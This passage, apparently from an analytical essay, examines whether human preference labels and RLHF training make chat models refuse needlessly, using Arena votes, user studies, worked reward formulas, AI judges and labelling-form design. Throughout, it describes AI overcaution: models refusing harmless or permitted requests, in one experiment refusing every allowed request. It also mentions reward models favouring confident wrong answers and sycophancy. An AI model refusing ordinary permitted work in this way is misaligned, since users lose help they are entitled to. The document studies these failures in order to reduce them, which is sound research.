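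Vague instructions probably give both motives more influence. The rater in the earlier example approves an answer only if the chance that a reviewer will object is below 10%. If the guidelines list household cleaning as an allowed subject, the rater might put that chance at 2% for the bleach answer and approve it. If the guidelines only warn against "harmful" responses, the rater might put it at 20% and choose the refusal. The penalties are the same, but the vague wording makes the rater less sure how the reviewer will judge the answer.

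Vague instructions also make shortcuts more tempting, because having to decide what "harmful" means each time makes careful judgement more work. The workers in Anthropic's first project mostly relied on their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, and their labels matched those of the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Such disagreement doesn't have to favour refusals, as the annotators who preferred the American hotline number show. When instructions are vague, raters who fall back on a dislike of evasive responses would choose answers more often.

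An experiment could separate the effect of wording from that of raters' fear of failing checks. Researchers could give the same pairs to four randomly chosen groups of raters, combining vague or precise instructions with strict or light checking. If only the wording matters, stricter checks should not change how often raters prefer refusals. If fear influences raters more when instructions are vague, stricter checks should increase the preference for refusals more among raters with vague instructions than among those with precise ones.

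## What people choose when a refusal is set against an answer

We can test directly whether people dislike non-answers by looking at records of their choices. The largest set of records comes from people who wrote their own prompts, so we also need to check whether paid raters judge the same way.

### Votes between two models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt and compare responses from two unnamed chat models. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), users can vote for one response, call it a tie, or mark both as unsatisfactory. The site's founders reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that more than 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes by January 2024.

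Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model to sort the rest. The model was 88% accurate on test examples. The categories separate ethical refusals from technical ones, where the model lacks the information or means to help, and both from answers with a disclaimer.

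| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won, and they almost never beat an ordinary response. Both models respond to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt can't explain this result. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, response length and how closely each response matched the prompt, an ethical refusal still reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

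Classifier errors are unlikely to explain the result, because any ordinary answers mistaken for refusals would have made refusals look more popular than they were.

Users were much more tolerant of disclaimers than of refusals, though answers with an ethical disclaimer won only 27% of the time against ordinary responses. Overall, these answers won slightly more often than ordinary responses did, probably because they were often compared with refusals.

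Many of the ethical refusals were probably needless. Pasch ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool doesn't apply a developer's own policy, which might still forbid some of these requests.

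Refusals did slightly better when the tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of comparisons instead of 7%. When the request involved illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied the rest. Refusals of sexual or violent requests won only 5% of the time.

Arena users' votes are a poor guide to when a model should refuse. Someone who asks for help with a crime has an obvious reason to prefer the model that gives it. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. Training on the original votes would push a model toward answering requests it should decline.

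Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, reached a similar result with a different method. They took 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024 and had an AI model mark which response showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. They measured how well these marks matched users' votes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Refusing to answer scored −0.05 and an avoidant tone −0.07.

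Those scores also depend on how often the two responses differ in a trait. If a trait separates the responses in only 6% of pairs, its score can't fall below −0.06, even if it loses every vote. A score as small as −0.05 could therefore reflect a strong dislike of a rare trait.

### What users do after a refusal

People may vote against a refusal because they can see a better response beside it. Outside the Arena, a user normally sees only one response and can carry on, try again or leave.

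Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often refusals make people leave. Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones can overstate the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages whatever the model does. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

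The method works because chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In one pair of conversations, two users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who sent another message.

There aren't enough exact duplicates to rely on alone, so for the main estimate Kireyev uses each prompt's content to predict how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue. Kireyev then compares refused conversations with answered ones that had similar prompts.

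Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, which gave 19 estimates, 13 of them reasonably precise. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other six showed no clear effect.

The loss was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. For every 100 conversations in which it refused, about 17 ended that would have continued if it had answered. The loss was about 13 points for the November 2023 version and 10 for the January 2024 version. The effect also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a general sample of conversations and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

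Leaving a conversation is only a rough sign of dislike, since people may leave because they accept a refusal or write again because it annoys them. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. Kireyev warns that many users in these collections are enthusiasts and testers, so the size of the effect may not apply to ordinary customers.

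Users who dislike a refusal can also switch to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied this in *User preferences for large language model refusals* by fitting a discrete choice model to Arena votes. This statistical method uses people's choices to estimate how much they value different features of the options. Their analysis accounted for users' willingness to make risky requests and the chance that a language model would refuse.

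One study of Arena votes found that proprietary models gave better responses overall but refused more often than open-source ones. This let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests, where users can prefer an inferior answer to a refusal. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models could gain market share. These market shares are estimates, since Arena users vote on responses from unnamed models and don't choose which model to use.

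### False answers and hedged answers

The alternative to a refusal is sometimes a made-up answer, because the model lacks the information to give a correct one. A rater who prefers the made-up answer trains the model to guess instead of outputting a refusal when it lacks the information.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to refusals and answers. They paid 599 people in the United States to rate responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others were false. Four of the five groups also saw refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Each person saw only one response per question.

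People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw no refusals rated an equal mix of correct and false answers 3.38 on average. Across all groups, correct answers scored about 0.75 higher than false ones, so false answers probably averaged about 3.

Participants could partly tell which answers were false, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value getting a definite answer even when they see it as less accurate. But an average can't show whether the people who spotted a false answer still liked it, and many may have been satisfied because they believed it.

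People's overall opinion of the AI system did not differ significantly between the groups, even though some people saw no refusals and others saw four. Someone can dislike each refusal without thinking less of a system that sometimes refuses. Preference labels normally record only judgements of individual responses, so they would reflect the dislike without showing whether it changed someone's opinion of the system.

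Hedged answers face a milder version of the same problem. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's, for expressions of doubt such as "I think it's". These appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones.

Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking displays of confidence. The difference for hedged responses is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether those responses were worse in other ways.

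A reward model trained on these datasets penalised doubt much more clearly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities and varied how confidently the response began. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

Newer reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every model tested preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to one that expressed doubt. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt. An ideal reward model would prefer a correct answer to be stated plainly, but it would prefer a wrong answer to be hedged.

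Raters have some reason to distrust hedged answers. In tests of current chat models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. However, about three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge, so a rater who treats hedging as a sign of error will miss most errors. If this rater also marks down hedged answers that are correct, the labels reward the model even less for warning users when it is unsure.

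These studies mostly look at usable answers that include a few words of doubt. Heavy hedging should do worse, but they don't measure it separately. The closest measure is probably avoidant tone, which Findeis and colleagues found that Arena users voted against.

### Refusals that people mind less

In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won more often when they were longer. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised their win rate by 9 percentage points, which is more than their average win rate of 8%. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did better, but by only 1.6 points per standard deviation.

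Technical refusals scored 2.5 points higher when they stayed close to the subject, but extra length made no clear difference. A user who wants today's gold price may not want a long explanation of why the model can't look it up.

Kireyev found a similar pattern in whether people left. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals lowered the share of users who continued by about 17 percentage points, and long ones lowered it by about 10. Neither result shows that length itself helps, because longer refusals often include reasons or alternatives.

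Nahar and colleagues tested the effect of explanations by adding a reason to some refusals, such as "as I found conflicting information". When only two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with a reason, refusals scored well below false answers.

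People rate partial compliance higher than a refusal with an explanation, according to Zheng and colleagues. They had 480 people send two requests to each of four simulated chatbots, which gave 3,840 ratings. The researchers supplied the requests and a reason for making each one. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to collect them for a light-hearted book or to turn them into insults.

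The researchers used GPT-4o to write five responses to each request, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. Participants rated the response they saw on qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and frustration. They liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance reduced positive impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and explanations and redirections fell in between.

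The assigned motive had little effect on its own. People preferred a full answer even when their assigned motive was malicious. But they were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they kept to it. Someone pretending to want material for insults may instead be judging how well the chatbot handled a harmless-looking question about jokes.

These partial answers never openly refused, so they may have been popular partly because people didn't notice what was missing. A vague answer could therefore avoid the penalty for refusing in preference labels, even when it gives the user nothing useful.

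### Users and paid raters

People judging their own prompts have several reasons to rate refusals more harshly than paid raters do. They are the ones left without an answer, and they know why they asked. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a drug knows the question is for work, but a rater reading the same question has to consider that a stranger might have a worse reason. The rater may also have instructions to judge harm, and a reviewer who checks whether the rater followed those instructions.

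But users can also be more forgiving than raters. Someone who tries to provoke a model out of curiosity may be pleased to see it refuse, and someone who asks an idle question loses little if it doesn't answer. Zhou and colleagues note that the paid participants in their experiments may behave differently from people who use a model for their own purposes.

The studies so far vary in who judged, whose requests they were and what question the judges answered.

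| Who judged | Whose requests | What they judged | How refusals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | Their own | Which response is better | Lost heavily |
| Paid participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues | The researchers' | Satisfaction | Scored below false answers |
| Paid participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues | The researchers', with an assigned motive | Helpfulness, appropriateness and other impressions | Scored below full answers |
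| Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues | The researchers' | Overall quality | Needless refusals lowered scores more than any other error |
| Crowd workers in Anthropic's red-teaming sessions | Their own, written to provoke | Which response is more harmful | Won often enough to make the model evasive, according to the researchers |

Paying people to judge someone else's question evidently isn't enough to make them favour refusals. The clearest exception in the table is the project that asked raters about harm. This fits the view that what raters are asked matters more than their wish to save effort or avoid blame, but the requests in that project were also far more provocative.

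The table also lacks the most important case, in which paid raters judge strangers' sensitive requests under a developer's policy and know that someone may check their labels. The participants who disliked refusals had no policy to follow and no reason to fear a complaint about the response they preferred.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several paid annotators judged each pair of responses to requests that came mostly from real users. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

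The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find out what caused them. One response complied and the other refused in only 5% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2. In one case, annotators disagreed over two responses to a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model refused the request and the other complied.

In MultiPref, 20% of annotator disagreements were over which of two refusals was better. These made up roughly 8% of all pairs in the dataset, compared with 2% for disagreements between complying and refusing. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements of this kind. In one pair of refusals, the user had asked why Latinos are privileged, and neither response answered the question as asked. One said that Latinos can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and corrected the user's assumption.

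These figures don't show whether annotators usually agree when choosing between a refusal and an answer. Such disagreements could be rare because annotators mostly agree or because few pairs contain exactly one refusal. The figures also don't show which response most annotators preferred, so we can't tell from them whether paid raters share the Arena users' dislike of refusals.

Some researchers have compared users and paid annotators by applying the same measurements to different datasets. Movva and colleagues did this with seven datasets and found large differences in taste. For example, Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators in Anthropic's dataset and PRISM disliked them. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's raters shared Arena users' preference for long, confident and factually correct responses, but wanted a more polite and less casual tone.

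The closest comparison for refusals is between Arena votes and Anthropic's published labels. Refusals did very badly in the Arena, but Oprea and Bâra found that they had little overall effect on which response Anthropic's workers chose. Paid raters may be more tolerant of refusals, or opposite effects in the helpfulness and red-teaming sessions may average out. The two datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being a user rather than a paid rater from the effect of the task.

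No published dataset seems to contain votes from users and paid raters on the same refusals. Researchers could create one fairly easily by asking paid raters which response is better in Arena pairs where one model refused. If the raters chose the refusal much more often than the original users did, the difference would have to come from the people or their situation, since the responses and the question would be the same.

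Reward models offer indirect evidence about the labels used to train them. Zheng and colleagues gave their five kinds of response to five reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. Among the refusals, these models often scored partial compliance lowest, although participants had liked it best. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several models scored a flat refusal highest.

The people who supplied the training labels may have cared more about safety than Zheng and colleagues' participants did. But some of the labels may have come from AI systems, and a reward model can also learn to penalise vague answers by training on ordinary comparisons without refusals. The reward models also disagreed with one another, and two ranked the full answer first for requests that looked harmful, whatever motive the prompt gave. Training on preference labels therefore doesn't always produce a preference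 for refusing.

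## How a small tilt in labels becomes a refusing model

Premise 5 is that training turns a tilt in the labels into model behaviour. Training pushes the model toward whichever response scores higher, so when a narrow majority of labels favours refusals, the model can learn to refuse much more often than raters preferred refusals. A small tilt would do little harm if the two rates matched.

### From a narrow majority to a habit

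Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. If A wins a share P of the comparisons, the gap is ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

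The developer then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Under ideal conditions, this training ends at

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

In this formula, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to a prompt, r(y) is the response's score, and π(y) is its probability after training. The strength of the penalty is β, so a smaller β lets the model drift further from the starting model. The formula uses ∝, "is proportional to", because the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

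Suppose a batch of prompts mentions household chemicals. The starting model refuses 10% of them, and 55% of the labels favour the refusal over the answer. The gap in scores is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.05, the gap divided by β is about 4, and exp(4) is about 55. Training therefore multiplies the odds of refusing by 55, from 1:9 to 55:9, and the model now refuses about 86% of these prompts.

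The same labels have less effect when the penalty is stronger.

| β | Training multiplies the odds of refusing by | Share of prompts refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

The refusal rate after training depends heavily on whether more or less than half of the labels favour the refusal. If only 45% did, training with β at 0.05 would cut refusals from 10% to about 0.2%. A tilt of ten percentage points can therefore turn a model that almost never refuses these prompts into one that usually does. The lazy raters in the earlier example, who raised the refusal's share of wins from 20% to 41%, would hardly affect the finished model, because the answer still wins most comparisons. A tilt should do the most damage on requests that already divide careful raters.

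Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that a bias in labels can create a gap in rewards, which training then amplifies. Their result about training applies to any behaviour, including refusals, but their experiments covered only sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

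They also analysed a simpler way to use a reward model, which is to generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. If each of 16 responses has a 10% chance of being a refusal, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them is. If refusals score above answers by any margin, however small, the user gets a refusal 81% of the time.

A small tilt in the labels can produce a refusing model only if the bias is consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might cause such a bias by shifting many raters' judgement in the same direction. Developers who check quality by looking for agreement between raters would miss this shift, because the raters would still agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured any effect.

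### What the example leaves out

The example is more useful for showing how amplification works than for predicting a real model's refusal rate. It assumes that the reward model fits the labels perfectly, that training reaches the ideal result, and that all answers get the same score.

The result can even reverse if the last assumption fails. Suppose refusals score 0.2 and most answers score 0, but one answer in a hundred is excellent and scores 0.6. Refusals still score higher on average, but with β at 0.05, training favours the excellent answers so strongly that refusals fall from 10% to about 0.4%. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring bad responses outweigh the higher average score of good ones.

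The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at 0.001, far below the 0.05 in the example, and thought it probably had very little effect for most of training. At that value, the formula would turn almost any majority into certainty, but real training runs stop long before reaching that point.

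The result also depends on how often the starting model refuses. With β at 0.05 and the same labels, a model that begins by refusing 1% of the prompts ends up refusing 36%, compared with 86% for one that begins at 10%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this dependence stops the trained model from matching raters' preferences. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the starting model never gives one of the responses, and training can't make it appear however strongly raters prefer it.

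### One phrase for every prompt

A model can easily overuse refusals because the same phrase fits every prompt. If "I can't help with that" earns a high score on a question about bleach, the model can give the same reply to questions about tax or poetry without learning anything new.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues investigated why early versions of their assistant overreacted to sensitive requests. They compared the model's scores with those of the responses in their labelled data and found that its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. They doubted that more harmlessness labels of the same kind would have helped, because the model has little room to improve if a plain refusal already counts as the least harmful response.

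The effect is even clearer in the OpenAI experiment, where human safety labels that made up only 1% of the reward model's training data caused a model to refuse every allowed request. Mu and colleagues found that the reward model scored refusals of allowed requests almost as high as helpful answers. The formula doesn't predict universal refusal from a near tie. The model probably learned to refuse everything because refusing forbidden requests earned high scores and refusing allowed ones lowered its score very little.

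Even accurate labels can have this effect, because a model may extend refusals to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A standard test question for this is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it learned to refuse harmful requests, and found that it began refusing harmless ones early in training. The researchers also measured how strongly training on one prompt would affect the response to another, and found an especially strong link between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful.

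*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to ordinary wording that also appears in harmful training requests. The researchers removed the openly harmful words from those training requests. For example, "write a convincing email to steal someone's password" might become "write a convincing email". The harmless requests that models refused were closer to these leftovers in the models' internal representations than the ones they answered.

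*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusals in safety training data into the stock statement that the model won't help and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to needless refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests. So we can't infer from a model's needless refusals that its raters favoured them.

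### Refusals from examples and policies

Developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, called demonstrations, before they train it on preference labels. If the demonstrations include needless refusals, the model can copy them even if no rater preferred a refusal to an answer. The demonstrations also help determine how often the model refuses when preference training begins, which affects how much that training can amplify refusals.

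Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public training data, more than half from the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. Many gave no reason for refusing. A developer who trains a new model on conversations like these may pass on an older model's tendency to refuse. The researchers searched for refusals instead of taking a random sample, so their count doesn't show how common refusals are in training data. They also note that some public datasets deliberately leave refusals out.

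Good demonstrations can reduce needless refusals. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues left out their demonstrations of ideal responses to safety-related requests. The model remained safe but refused more of the requests it should have answered.

A developer's policy may also require refusals that users find pointless. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse any prompt that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a newer policy based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use. Refusing that question under the old policy might have annoyed a crime novelist, but more careful raters would not have prevented the refusal, because the policy required it.

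### AI judges and ethical refusals

AI systems now make many of the judgements that people once made, and they may have a tilt of their own. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the earlier study of users' votes. The models saw the prompt and both responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie.

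AI judges declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises the win rates they give to every kind of response. The last two columns of the table therefore exclude ties.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: won | Lost | Tied | Ethical refusals: won, without ties | Technical refusals: won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 31% |
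| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% | 27% |

Even with ties excluded, ethical refusals did more than twice as well with the AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama, as with users. Technical refusals did about equally well with all three. After Pasch adjusted for response length and how closely the response matched the prompt, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

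The AI judges still preferred the other response to the refusal more often than not, so training on their overall preferences wouldn't necessarily produce a model that refuses everything. Their leniency toward refusals would matter most on requests where it leads a majority of judgments to favor the refusal. Some of this leniency may be justified, since Arena users often vote against refusals even when a model should decline the request. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right.

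Pasch suspects that the judges favour ethical refusals because their own safety training rewarded them, but the study didn't test this. If so, a developer who uses one model to judge the next could pass the preference on. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A judge's ability also seems to matter. Mu and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with AI graders of four sizes, and the models trained with larger graders made fewer needless refusals. Those trained with the smallest graders mostly learned to refuse.

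### How developers produce safety labels now

OpenAI's published methods have moved away from asking people to compare responses to sensitive requests. In 2024, Mu and colleagues split a written policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental", and had an AI grader estimate whether each was true. They combined the results into a safety score and added it to the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels. They labelled only 518 responses themselves, to adjust the grader's instructions.

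In the team's own evaluation, the resulting model refused about 3% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 15% for the model trained on human safety labels. It was slightly less safe, since about 3% of its responses contained unsafe content and none of the other model's did. In another test, adding the AI-graded rules to the overcautious reward model cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. A later stage of training can therefore correct a tilt that came from human labels.

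OpenAI changed the method again for GPT-5, released in 2025, with what it calls safe-completion training. OpenAI first gives a model the written policy for a type of request and has it reason about the policy before responding. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe responses. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

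In the next stage, reward models score each response for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

reward = h × s

With invented scores for the question about car thieves, a bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Detailed instructions for stealing a particular car might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal no longer earns a high reward merely by being harmless. When the model can't answer safely, it can earn more than a bare refusal would by explaining why and suggesting a safe alternative.

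This works only if the helpfulness scores are sensible, and some other reward models have scored partial compliance very low. The paper's main text doesn't say whether human labels were used to train GPT-5's reward models.

To check the results, OpenAI had three to five reviewers compare each pair of responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated about 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. When asked which response better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, they again chose the safe-completion model much more often.

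These reviewers' choices suggest that they don't consistently favour refusals when asked to weigh both helpfulness and harm, even when judging strangers' sensitive requests, where we might most expect them to. But the comparison was between two models that each sometimes answered and sometimes refused, so it doesn't show how often reviewers preferred a refusal to an answer.

Other developers seem to be moving in a similar direction. According to the OpenAI paper, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that follow the policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Anthropic's crowd workers still supply some human preference labels, but it isn't public how much these labels count in decisions about refusals.

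In OpenAI's 2024 method, human labels still shaped the helpfulness score, and raters would usually have reason to give a needless refusal a lower score. People also wrote the policy and tested the graders. An overcautious rater probably has less direct influence on refusals in such a system than in Anthropic's 2022 project. However, a mistake in the policy or the AI grader can affect every response the system scores.

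Replacing human raters hasn't solved the problem. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) report that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless requests, and that teaching models to reason before responding only partly helps. Kim and Kumar trained a model without collecting new human preference labels, using safety scores from an automatic moderation tool and helpfulness scores from a reward model and an AI judge. It refused fewer harmless requests than comparable open models without becoming less safe.

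## Letting raters skip, tie or reject both responses

A rater who compares an answer about tax law with a refusal may have no idea which is better. If the form requires a choice, the rater may pick the refusal because it can't mislead anyone. A skip button would keep that label out of the training data. But raters could also use the button to avoid any pair that takes effort, which would leave the developer without labels for the requests where the model most needs training.

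Letting raters skip pairs they can't judge can remove a bias toward refusals, but it also removes hard pairs from the data. Suppose raters compare a refusal with an answer in each of 100 pairs. They can judge 70 of the pairs and choose the refusal in 14 of them. They can't judge the other 30, where experts would choose the refusal 15 times, so refusals should win 29 times in total. If raters have to choose and pick the refusal in 27 of the 30 hard pairs, refusals win 41 times. If they skip all 30, refusals win 14 of the remaining 70, or 20%, and the data no longer include the 15 hard pairs in which the model should have refused. If they skip only half of the hard pairs and still choose the refusal in 90% of the others, refusals win about 32% of the remaining 85.

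A rater's guess on a hard pair gives the developer almost no information, so skipping the pair loses information only if nobody else labels it. The developer can avoid that loss by passing skipped pairs to someone who can judge them, but this costs more.

### Five answers that express no preference

Raters can abstain for several reasons, and each calls for different treatment in training.

| Option | What the rater means | Sensible treatment in training |
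|---|---|---|
| Skip | "Someone else should judge this" | Leave the pair out until someone else has judged it |
| Unsure | "I tried and couldn't tell" | Collect more labels, since the pair may be hard for everyone |
| Tie | "They are equally good" | Teach the reward model to give them similar scores |
| Both good | "Either would do" | Treat both as acceptable, without assuming they are equal |
| Both bad | "Neither will do" | Treat neither as a good example, and find a better response |

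Labelling forms sometimes combine skipping a pair with rejecting both responses. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a single option for pairs in which both responses were wrong and pairs they couldn't judge reliably. A developer who sees that label can't tell whether the pair needs new responses or a different rater.

A "both bad" option is especially useful when one response is a refusal. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. One response needlessly refuses, and the other wrongly says the combination never causes problems. A rater who has to choose will probably pick the refusal as less dangerous, so a response the rater considers bad wins the comparison. A "both bad" button prevents this, but it also discards the rater's opinion that the false answer is worse. The developer could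 keep both judgements by asking raters which response is better and then whether the better one is acceptable.

Recording "both bad" as a tie would be a mistake because it would train the reward model to score the false answer as highly as the refusal. Combining the two also makes results harder to interpret. Many ethical refusals tied in Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena, but some of those ties were probably "both bad" votes, since the analysis had no separate category for them.

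Raters' standard for voting "both are bad" can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share of ties did not change.

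Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people's standards rise as they get used to better models. A developer who combines "both bad" labels from different years may therefore be mixing different standards. These voters were users, though, and paid raters with written guidelines might change less.

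### What happens to ties in training

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers usually use to turn labels into scores, has no place for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe an extension that Davidson published in 1970. It gives each response a strength, λ, equal to exp(r), where r is the response's score. The chances of a win for A and of a tie are then

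P(A beats B) = λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B) ÷ (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B))

The number ν (nu) sets how readily raters declare a tie. If ν is 0, they never do, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If ν is 1, two equally strong responses tie half the time.

Suppose an answer has a strength of 4, a refusal has a strength of 1, and ν is 1. The tie term is 2 × √4 = 4, and the bottom of each fraction is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Out of 90 raters, we expect 40 to prefer the answer, 10 to prefer the refusal and 40 to declare a tie. The true gap in scores is ln(4), or about 1.39. The table shows the gap a developer would estimate with each way of handling the 40 ties.

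| Treatment of the 40 ties | Wins for the answer | Wins for the refusal | Estimated gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Davidson's model | 40 | 10 | 1.39 |
| Drop them | 40 | 10 | 1.39 |
| Count each as half a win for both | 60 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Force a choice, and raters flip a coin | 60 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Force a choice, and raters pick the refusal | 40 | 50 | −0.22 |

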